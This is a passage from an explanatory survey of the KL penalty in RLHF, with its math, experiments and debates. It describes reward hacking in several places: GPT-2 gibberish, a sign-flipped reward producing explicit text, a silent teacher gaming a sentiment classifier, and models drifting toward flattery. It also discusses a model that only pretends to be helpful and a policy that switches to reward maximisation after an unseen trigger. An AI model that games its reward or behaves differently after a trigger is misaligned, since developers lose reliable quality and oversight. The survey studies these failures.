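*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one test, the reward was a classifier's confidence that a passage was positive. Without the penalty, the model wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. In a second run, with a bonus for variety instead of the penalty, the model still wrote gibberish.

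The second run is informative because the KL term itself has two parts:

−β KL(π || π_ref) = β H(π) + β E_{y∼π}[ log π_ref(y|x) ].

H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The other part of the penalty favours answers that are likely under the reference. An entropy bonus alone didn't keep the text readable, so this other part must have contributed much of that effect. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately relied on the penalty to maintain coherence and relevance, and asked people to judge only the style of a passage.

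A coding error also provided an unplanned test. It reversed the sign of the reward and altered the penalty in a way that kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The text was still fluent because the reference, which was made from human writing, preserved the model's ability to write while the reversed reward pushed it towards the content labellers rated lowest.

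Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a supervised summarisation model as the reference. They used the penalty to keep the policy's summaries varied and similar to those the reward model was trained on. When the penalty was too weak, people liked the summaries less as the predicted reward rose. One model trained with too weak a penalty summarised a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend were in much the same style.

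A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still gives protection from the reward model's errors as the reason for the penalty.

### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues think the KL penalty would be needed even if the reward had no errors, because training on reward alone makes a model settle on its top-scoring answer. Without the penalty, the objective for a prompt is Σ π(y) r(y), a weighted average of the rewards. Any probability on a lower-scoring answer pulls that average down. They argue that always giving one answer is a bad target for a language model, even when that answer is the best one.

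With the penalty, the earlier derivation gives the objective for one prompt as

J(π) = −β KL(π || π_opt) + β log Z.

The last term is constant, so although the penalty measures divergence from the reference, the full objective measures divergence from π_opt, which already contains the reward.

To show that the target is a Bayesian posterior, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means roughly that an answer meets the standard set by the reward. Let its probability for answer y be exp(r(y)/β). Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but a developer can subtract the highest possible reward from every score, if there is one, without changing the optimum. Bayes' rule then gives

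p(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / p(O = 1),

which is the tilted distribution, with p(O = 1) in the place of Z. The reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, subtracting 1 from every reward makes the likelihood 1 for either correction, 0.37 for agreement and 0.0025 for gibberish. If we draw answers from the reference and keep each one with that probability, we keep about 65% of them. Of those, 31% are plain corrections, 46% are warm corrections and 23% are agreement, the same mix as in the optimum. Reinforcement learning trains a network to produce this filtered mix directly. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference. J(π)/β is never more than log p(O = 1), and the gap between them is the policy's KL divergence from the posterior.

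*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's multi-step records and notes that researchers in control theory already knew the result. The correction for random tool outputs still applies.

This reading has the practical benefit of separating two ways training can fail. The posterior may be the wrong target, or the network may approximate a good target poorly. Filtering also draws samples from this posterior, so a developer could inspect some filtered answers before paying for a training run.

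Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that closeness to a target distribution, not reward maximisation, explains the method's success. They point out that reinforcement learning without the penalty produces degenerate text, whereas generative distributional control, which minimises a forward divergence without reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. Their conclusion seems too strong. The target in generative distributional control also encodes what people want, so the comparison doesn't show that preferences are unimportant. And reinforcement learning without a penalty no longer usually fails, as Shah and colleagues' program-prediction runs showed. A reward that checks for a correct answer is much less exploitable than a sentiment classifier.

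### Predicting text or choosing the best answer

Some alignment researchers rejected the premise that a model should preserve a distribution. They argued that if one answer is the best, a model should give it every time. If a user wants ten different suggestions, the reward should be lower for suggestions that resemble earlier ones. (GX-Chen and colleagues' method of adding reward to rare good answers reflects a similar idea.) These researchers saw staying close to web text as a stopgap that keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for developers to update the reward model. They thought other ways of limiting change would work just as well, and that the long-term solution is to specify better what people want.

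Defenders of the penalty doubt that the specification will ever be good enough. People can judge whether an answer reads well, but often can't judge whether a complicated claim is true. Training hard on their approval would therefore favour whatever persuades them, and staying close to existing text limits the damage.

The four-answer example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the labellers like flattery, so agreement earns 1 and either correction earns 0.5. The reference agrees with the false statement 40% of the time. Optimizing for reward alone would raise that to 100%, but with the KL penalty at β = 0.5 the optimum is 68%. The protection weakens quickly as β falls, and at β = 0.1 the optimum is 99%. With the original, accurate rewards, however, the same penalty at β = 0.5 left agreement at 23% instead of zero. Whether the anchor helps on a given matter depends on whether the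 reference or the reward is the better guide to it.

Defenders also have predictive models in mind. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines whether developers could safely use language models as predictors of the world. Staying close to the data is part of a predictor's purpose, so the reward should act like a condition, such as "the text is polite", and leave the prediction otherwise intact. A strong KL penalty keeps the update modest, whereas with no penalty the update is infinite, as though the reward were absolute truth.

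This dispute is partly about what a language model is for. The objection to variety is strong for an agent that must choose one action. Korbak and colleagues reply that the full distribution is useful even for translation or summarisation, where a user wants only one result, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because methods that compare many samples often beat the single most likely output. That is a good reason to keep some spread in the answers, but not necessarily the reference's spread. The argument about bad feedback seems stronger to me, and it applies to agents and predictors alike.

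### Whether a reward counts as evidence

A posterior is only as reliable as its likelihood, and a reward score usually isn't a likelihood. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. At β = 1, those odds multiply the reference's odds once. At β = 0.1, they multiply them ten times, as if ten independent people had made the same judgment. But the scores come from a single reward model, so any mistake in them is counted ten times without any added evidence.

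Ziegler and colleagues' settings show how far practice can be from a cautious Bayesian update. They rescaled the reward so that the reference's answers had a standard deviation of 1, and used β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At the exact optimum, if one answer's reward was one standard deviation higher than another's, its relative odds would be multiplied by about 300 trillion. Yet when two labellers chose the best of four summaries, they agreed only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Ziegler and colleagues found that training on a simpler task stopped well short of the optimum, so the real change was probably much smaller. In that case, though, the length of training helped limit the update, a role the Bayesian account assigns to β.

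Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing such settings, that reward models can be exploited, and that the people supplying the judgments may not represent the wider population. They also say it doesn't yet explain why reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in some RLHF experiments. This last gap may be smaller than they thought. If the rewards of the reference's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilted distribution's average reward is exactly σ√(2 KL) higher than the reference's.

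*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes a way to make the reward serve as actual evidence. A developer asks people how likely it is that an answer has some property, and uses the logarithm of their estimate as the reward. At β = 1, the optimal policy is the reference conditioned on that property, provided the estimates are right. Failing that, a bounded reward at least limits the size of the update.

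### Faults in the prior

The other weak point is the reference, since human-like text can be a good default for fluency but not for truth. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from their pretrained model on each of two datasets, and only six were accurate on each. The rest looked natural but often contained falsehoods. After training on human judgments, with the same model as the reference, 26 and 29 were accurate, mainly because the model had learned to copy sentences from the source.

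Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models reproduce offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty from their training data, and they warn that this data over-represents sexist and racist viewpoints, among others. They propose correcting the prior with evidence about which texts are acceptable. If a developer wants a model never to curse, the likelihood can be zero for any text with a curse word and one for everything else. The posterior then contains no cursing and keeps all other texts in their original proportions. So a fault in the prior need not persist if someone can define and detect it.

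Defenders of the reference rely on human-like text as the safer default against faults that nobody has defined. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a reward for helpfulness might produce a model of "a very helpful AI" or one of "an AI pretending to be helpful", because both can get the same score. The KL penalty can't distinguish them either, but if the reference rarely writes as a pretender and both get exactly the same reward, the odds formula keeps pretenders just as rare relative to sincere helpers at any β above zero. Reward alone would not determine that ratio. If pretenders score slightly higher, however, a very small β can make them dominant.

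The default also varies in how human it is. Pretraining penalises a model mainly for giving too little probability to text that people wrote, and much less for writing things no person would. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that the narrowing caused by reinforcement learning could improve safety by removing some of this non-human text. It also warns that further training on a model's own outputs could teach it to predict AI systems instead of people. An SFT reference trained on AI-written answers would have this problem, and a KL penalty toward that reference would preserve the habits of AI systems along with those of human writers.

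## The case that the anchor locks in the reference's biases

Korbak and colleagues treat the reference as a prior and expect good evidence to correct its faults. Critics of the penalty start from the same tilted distribution and point out that part of the reference's bias remains even when the reward model makes no errors and training reaches its exact target. In their view, neither better feedback nor longer training will remove it.

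In this argument, "bias" means the gap between how often a model gives an answer and how often it should, judged by people's preferences or by whether the answer is correct. In this sense, a model can be biased against a political opinion, a name for a fictional doctor or a way of solving a geometry problem.

### A perfect reward and a skewed result

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider prompts with no single correct answer, such as a request to suggest a drink. They want the model's answers to match people's preferences, so if 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, the model should suggest coffee 60% of the time. They also assume that the reward model captures these preferences exactly. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for coffee then exceeds the reward for tea by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

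At β = 1, training multiplies the reference's odds by people's odds. Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee to tea and the reward reflects this precisely, but the reference suggests coffee 20% of the time and tea 80%. The products are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for coffee and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for tea, so the trained model suggests coffee in 0.12/0.44, or about 27%, of its answers, even though most people prefer it. It would match people's preferences at β = 1 only if the reference suggested both drinks equally often.

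A smaller β weakens the reference's influence, but it also exaggerates the reward.

| β | Coffee, if the reference gives it 20% | Coffee, if the reference gives it 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 69% |
| 0.226 | 60% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 98% |

At β = 0.226 the first model happens to match the population, but the same setting makes the second model choose coffee far too often. A developer uses one β for all prompts, and the reference's skew varies across them, so no value of β works in general.

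*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that RLHF and DPO typically use a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, the majority's preference outweighs everything else. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers, the reference model gives both equally often, and β is 0.1, then the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

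Stopping training early doesn't reliably help. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it can reduce the bias, but training is still moving toward the wrong target. At β = 1, a run that stops early leaves coffee between 20% and 27%, which is further from 60% than 27% is. At β = 0.1, coffee rises from 20% toward 94%, and a run could stop near 60% only by luck.

Xiao and colleagues also show that the skew remains if a developer replaces the KL divergence with another from the large family of f-divergences, which includes both directions of KL. In each case the optimum multiplies an answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward. In the drinks example, a forward-KL penalty at β = 1 raises coffee to 28% instead of 27%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, nevertheless argue that other f-divergences are a neglected remedy for the loss of variety in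 training with verifiable rewards. The two positions are compatible, because changing the divergence leaves the skew in the ideal optimum but may still change how a real network trains and how much variety it loses along the way.

The size of the skew in practice is harder to determine. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the reference's probabilities for the two texts. One was usually far more likely than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length explains much of this, because a text's probability is a product over its tokens and shrinks quickly as the text grows. If so, the measurement is weak evidence about opinions, because thousands of different texts can recommend coffee and the share of coffee recommendations depends on their total probability.

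### Matching preferences without the reference

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a regulariser that would make the model match people's preferences exactly. They add a term R(π(y)) to the reward and require the optimum to be proportional to exp(r(y)). With the probabilities constrained to sum to one, the optimum satisfies

r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant.

At the desired optimum, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

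R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π R(π), so integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Neither constant affects which policy is best. The reference no longer appears in the formula, and because the average of −log π is the policy's entropy, the only regulariser left is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1.

The entropy bonus fails badly on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of options a model is choosing among at each token. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 7 after ordinary RLHF and 2,344 after training with the bonus, and it struggled to write natural sentences. Llama-2-7B did better, with a perplexity of 5.48 after ordinary RLHF and 7.15 with the bonus. There are far more meaningless strings than meaningful ones, and a reward model that has learned from sensible answers may not score all the meaningless ones low enough.

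Their compromise applies the entropy bonus to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. To test it, they measured how far the model's preference probabilities for pairs of responses diverged from the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the new method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 nats. For OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, the best setting reduced it from 1.16 to 0.68 nats.

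These are real improvements, but the match is still poor. A model would score 1.57 nats if it always gave a response that the reward model favoured only 21% of the time. The Llama model's answers also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average. Their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method built around an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues think the model may have concentrated on responses above the likelihood threshold. So the experiment supports their claim about matching preferences better than it supports any claim about variety.

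### Equally good answers

Even when a program checks the answers and there are no preferences to match, the correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference, whatever the value of β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues centre their case on this and on the huge gaps in probability that slight differences in reward produce when β is small.

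In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, was asked for a random number that was either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. The training was repeated with several values of β and several random seeds, and in all but one of the ordinary runs the model ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

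That is worse than the formula predicts, since the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s. The likely reason is that training drifts toward answers that are already common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to this drift rather than to the KL penalty. The two accounts are compatible because the reference determines which answer starts out more common, the updates make it more common still, and the penalty can at best pull the model back to the reference's imbalance.

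The remedy in that paper is to divide each reward by the share of sampled answers that reached the same outcome. In a two-dimensional grid task with four equally good regions, standard training settled on one region, while the adjusted version found all four and came about nine times closer to the intended distribution. However, the method needs outcomes that a program can count, because if every sampled essay is unique, all of them get the same adjustment. It also aims to give each outcome a share proportional to its reward, so mediocre answers keep a share too. In the four-answer example, with gibberish earning zero, agreement with the false statement would still make up 20% of answers.

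GX-Chen and colleagues instead correct the reward with the reference's own probabilities. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), has these steps:

1. Sample a batch of answers and set a threshold for a good one.
2. Among the good answers, find the one that the reference considers most likely, and call it z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) ).
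4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

The added term exactly offsets the reference's preference for z. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, the term equals the extra 0.2 calculated earlier for the plain correction. At the new optimum, each correction makes up 40% of answers, and agreement falls from 23% to 20%.

On the task with 1s and 2s, MARA worked as intended, and many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often. The researchers also trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on creative questions, and they trained a model that designs drug-like molecules. In the table, the chat baseline is RLOO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the molecule counts are averages over five runs.

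| Test | Standard training | MARA |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: score from a separate reward model | 1.28 | 1.45 |
| Chat: distinct kinds of answer | 3.88 | 4.14 |
| Chat: variety of meaning | 0.192 | 0.186 |
| Molecules scoring at least 0.80, first task | 6,569 | 6,834 |
| Molecules scoring at least 0.85, first task | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| Molecules scoring at least 0.80, second task | 5,433 | 5,635 |
| Molecules scoring at least 0.85, second task | 1,098 | 1,235 |

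The gain in distinct kinds of answer is about the size of its standard error, although a version with a forward-KL penalty did better, at 4.62. The chemistry model found 4% to 12% more good molecules, but on the first task at the lower threshold, these molecules fell into fewer structurally different groups (59, down from 67). MARA makes individual answers equally likely, and ten near-copies of one idea count as ten answers. The evidence for MARA is therefore strongest on the number task, where every answer is a different idea.

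### Raters who favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, think the reward usually favours the reference's habits, whereas the argument so far has assumed it is neutral about them. Their reason is that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and a pretrained model gives such text a high probability. Raters who prefer it are therefore unintentionally rewarding the reference's habits.

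They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured each answer's typicality by its average log-probability per token under a base model. The more typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, with an estimated weight on typicality of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Part of this effect may not be bias, since clear and conventional writing can really be more helpful.

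If w is that weight, the reward is r_true + w log π_ref, and the optimum becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) × exp( r_true(y)/β ).

Raising the reference's probabilities to a power above 1 makes its common answers even more common. Suppose two jokes are equally funny and the reference tells them 60% and 40% of the time. With w = 0.57, the first joke's share rises to 65% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.1. Loosening the anchor by lowering β therefore strengthens the reference's bias toward the first joke, the opposite of what a developer would expect. These figures are illustrative, because the researchers estimated w from per-token averages, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

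The variety remains in the network. *Verbalized Sampling* recovers much of it by changing the prompt, for instance by asking for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Users who ask an ordinary question still get the narrow range of answers.

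Some of the narrowing also happens before the penalty applies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO, and that some models are more varied than their target. If the loss comes during supervised fine-tuning, the reference is already narrow, and the penalty holds the policy to that narrower range.

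*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO, the later stage, reduced it. After DPO, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. This is a doubtful measure of harm, because a truthful model should answer many of those questions consistently.

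### Separating variety from closeness

The two parts of the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the preference for text that the reference finds likely, have the same weight. Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of variety to this coupling. Their method, soft preference learning, uses a weight α for entropy and a separate weight β for closeness:

E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] + α H(π) + β E_{y∼π}[ log π_ref(y|x) ].

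The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) × exp( r(x,y)/α ). Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward keeps its original scale, while the reference is raised to the power 0.1, which almost removes its skew. The biased drinks model would then suggest coffee 57% of the time, close to the 60% that people want. Under the ordinary penalty, it would suggest coffee 27% of the time at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.1.

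The claim that KL regularisation causes the collapse in variety is overstated, since reward alone would leave even less variety. The ordinary KL penalty does protect variety, but strengthening that protection also holds the model closer to the reference.

In experiments with Mistral-7B, a model trained with DPO kept naming the doctor in its short stories Amelia. Soft preference learning produced more varied answers of the same quality than raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to make a model's word choices more random. On the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10%, although DPO did better on easy and medium problems. Soft preference learning also gave confidence levels that better matched accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

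The best results came from values of α between the ordinary penalty and full proportional representation. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise is one reason. Raters in their dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may be error, so exaggerating the majority's preference works like taking a vote. The whole argument rests on the assumption that raters disagree because their tastes differ, in which case matching a 60–40 split makes sense. If the 40% have misread the question, the model should ignore their choice.

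### Who loses when minority answers shrink

Who loses out depends on β. A large β disadvantages people who prefer answers the reference rarely gives, even if they are the majority, as with coffee in the first example, while a small β disadvantages the minority among the raters.

Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives all four answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal model recommends the minimum wage in 99.996% of answers. The other three views, which 45% of people hold, share the remaining 0.004%. A person who asks once may notice nothing wrong, because the loss appears only across many users, who nearly all get the same answer.

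Anyone who uses a model to learn what other people want is more directly exposed. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80. Some researchers also use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt required an even spread over several options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the favoured option was more than a million times as likely as its rival. The paper links the failure to instruction tuning in general, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from the KL penalty.

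*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that Gemma, a Google model, overuses the name Elara and that other models overuse Elias. It cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's frequent use of Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. If a developer fine-tunes the reference on stories like these, a reward for good writing puts little pressure on the policy to use another name.

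### How far a better reward can go

Defenders of the penalty reply that developers can remove a bias by making the reward depend on it. This works when β is small and the reward model can reliably detect the fault, as with slurs. The reply is less convincing for the critics' examples, which mostly concern answers that are acceptable individually but appear in the wrong proportions.

A reward model usually scores one answer at a time, so it can miss repetition across answers. A story about Dr. Amelia may deserve full marks on its own, even if she also appears in many of the model's other stories. Dividing rewards by frequency avoids this problem when a program can count the outcomes, but someone still has to decide whether to count names, plots or opinions.

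Correcting the reference's biases through the reward also requires precision. Suppose the reference gives one of two equally good answers 99 times as often as the other. To balance them, the rarer answer needs an extra reward of 4.6β. At β = 0.001 that is only 0.0046, but an error of 0.005 in the reward would leave one answer 148 times as common as the other. At β = 1 the same error would barely matter, but the correction would have to be 4.6, more than a reward between 0 and 1 can supply. A small β therefore makes it very hard to balance two answers, even though it makes removing one easy. MARA avoids the problem by calculating the correction exactly and ignoring differences in reward above its threshold, so an answer that barely passes is treated the same as the best one.

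The correction also requires a reward that misstates what people want. For the drinks model to suggest coffee 60% of the time at β = 1, the reward would have to imply that 86% of people prefer coffee. In general, the reward would have to include an extra −β log π_ref(y) term, which cancels the reference's part of the penalty and leaves only the entropy bonus. Adding this term for every possible answer leaves the same regulariser that ruined OPT-1.3B's prose, because nothing in the formula distinguishes the reference's low probability for coffee from its low probability for gibberish.

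The workable methods therefore correct the reference only where there is reason to distrust its relative probabilities. MARA does so among answers above a reward threshold, and Xiao and colleagues' compromise does so among answers that are plausible under the reference. *SAGE*, a method for training reasoning models, reshapes the anchor where the model is uncertain and several lines of reasoning look plausible. It keeps the anchor elsewhere because removing it can lead a model to exploit flaws in the reward. All three use a rough rule to separate the reference's biases from its knowledge, and a rule based on plausibility could wrongly exclude a minority view that the reference almost never expresses.

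## The case that a KL penalty is a poor safeguard

Sceptics of the KL penalty argue that a policy can stay close to its reference in KL and still behave very differently. If so, the penalty protects a model's good habits, and locks in its bad ones, less firmly than its defenders and other critics assume. The bounds on single behaviours support this view, since a divergence of one nat is enough to raise a behaviour from one answer in a million to almost one in ten. The sceptics add that real rewards and real references can go wrong exactly where KL divergence is least sensitive.

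### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the scoring error. It finds that how much true value a policy gains as training raises U depends on how often very large errors occur.

Let F(x) be the probability that the error in an answer drawn from the reference model exceeds x. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, e^(tx) F(x) grows without limit as x increases. This means that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Financial returns are often heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

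With a heavy tail, a policy can gain reward almost for free:

1. Pick a very high score t.
2. Raise the combined probability of all answers that score above t to c/t, keeping their proportions.
3. Scale every other answer down slightly.

The average reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of answers now scores above t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/F(t)). For a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises. It doesn't shrink for an exponential tail, because log(1/F(t)) is then proportional to t.

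The table applies these steps with c = 10 to a heavy tail, F(x) = 1/x³, and a light one, F(x) = e^(−x).

| Score t | Share of answers moved | Heavy tail: gain | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: gain | Light tail: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10 |

Moving ten times as much probability multiplies the gain by ten, and raising t brings the KL divergence back down, so the reward has no ceiling under any KL limit. Average true value does have a ceiling if V is light-tailed, and a policy that barely diverges from the reference has almost the same average V. The policy can therefore get an enormous reward while being hardly better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

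A larger β doesn't help when the reward is heavy-tailed. The normalising constant Z in the tilted distribution is then infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no optimum.

This proves that such policies exist, not that training will find them. In the table's first row, the reference model gives the high-scoring answers a combined probability of one in a billion, so training that learns from its own samples would probably never see one. Kwa and colleagues also say that where a run ends up depends on the training dynamics. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hit a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They argue that once the reward is large under a fixed cap, an efficient way to raise it further is to make the rare exploits more severe while letting ordinary answers get worse.

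### When the errors are mild

The conclusion can reverse when errors are light-tailed. If the error is also independent of true value, exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so the tilt reweights true value exactly as a perfect reward would. The error adds some divergence but doesn't lower quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that as β falls toward zero, the optimum's average true value rises without limit, provided that V has no upper limit.

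Independence between error and true value is a demanding condition, and weaker versions of it are not enough. In one example, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, and for the rest it has random errors with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and neither the errors nor the true values are heavy-tailed. But the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers with lucky errors, so selecting harder for score never produces answers more than one standard deviation better than average.

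To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling overrated. Producing the best one in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

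This is fairly good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a danger with those two models. It's weaker evidence about errors, because the measurements cover total reward and the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible strings. A developer can also rule the problem out by bounding the reward, but this has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

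A pass-or-fail check avoids this failure because it is bounded, but it can still pass wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the KL penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so it can't favour a right answer over a wrong one that also passes unless the reference model already does.

### References that imitate people

Suppose the reward is flawed and the developer relies on the reference to keep the policy within what decent people would do. The reference is only a model of those people, so a policy can be close to it without being close to them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple case in which people never take a certain action, but a model trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The model is an excellent imitation, since the divergence of the people from the model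 is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the model incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the people is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses Bayes' rule over every possible computer program, with shorter programs more likely at the outset. The proof constructs a policy that the imitator can't rule out:

1. Take some simple event that has never happened in the training data.
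2. For each program that might describe the people, add a variant that behaves identically until the event and pursues maximum reward afterwards.
3. The variant is longer only by the instructions for recognising the event and finding a high-reward plan.
4. Because the event has never happened, no data favour the original over the variant, so the variant keeps a fixed share of the imitator's belief.

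A policy that follows the variants adds to its KL divergence for that switch only once. Each extra bit of program halves the variant's share, which adds at most 0.69 nats, so 100 extra bits would add at most 69 nats in total, no matter how long the agent runs or how well the people behaved. More training data helps only by covering more of the simple events, and the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

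No real language model is such an imitator, so they ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. In each conversation, the policy wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral, which was also the reference model, wrote the student's. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, scored by a small sentiment classifier. An ordinary fixed penalty was hard to tune, because either it failed to restrain the policy once the policy had found a high-reward strategy, or the policy never learned anything. So they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

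With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The policy used most of its budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of pairs and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%. In longer conversations at 20 nats, the share of empty lines rose even though the divergence per token was lower.

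Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, though this is a guess about the training data. The result may also have a narrower cause than uncertainty about people, since base models tend to continue any repetitive pattern. Nor did it depend on the theorem's claim that high-reward plans are simple. But the experiment shows that a KL budget that looks tight per token can allow a permanent change of behaviour, so total divergence over a conversation is a better figure for developers to watch than divergence per token.

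Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the reference to an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the data that remains plausible. If the true description of the people being imitated is among those explanations, a policy is at least as far from the imitator as from the people, so a KL limit measured against the imitator also limits how far the policy can move from the people. Because the imitator uses the lowest probabilities, they sum to less than one, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a usable approximation of this imitator for a large model.

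They attribute only part of the problem to KL. With total variation distance, another common measure of how distributions differ, only reward-maximising actions ever become more likely, even when the reference perfectly matches the people it imitates.

### An early test against stopping early

The best-known experiment on the penalty's practical effect is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled comparisons for training smaller reward models, and policies trained on the smaller models' scores. The researchers could then track the "true" score, given by the large model, during training.

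Writing d for the square root of KL(π || π_ref), they found that the true score in reinforcement learning followed

true score = d (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. The score rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and higher. A policy five times as large peaked at almost the same divergence.

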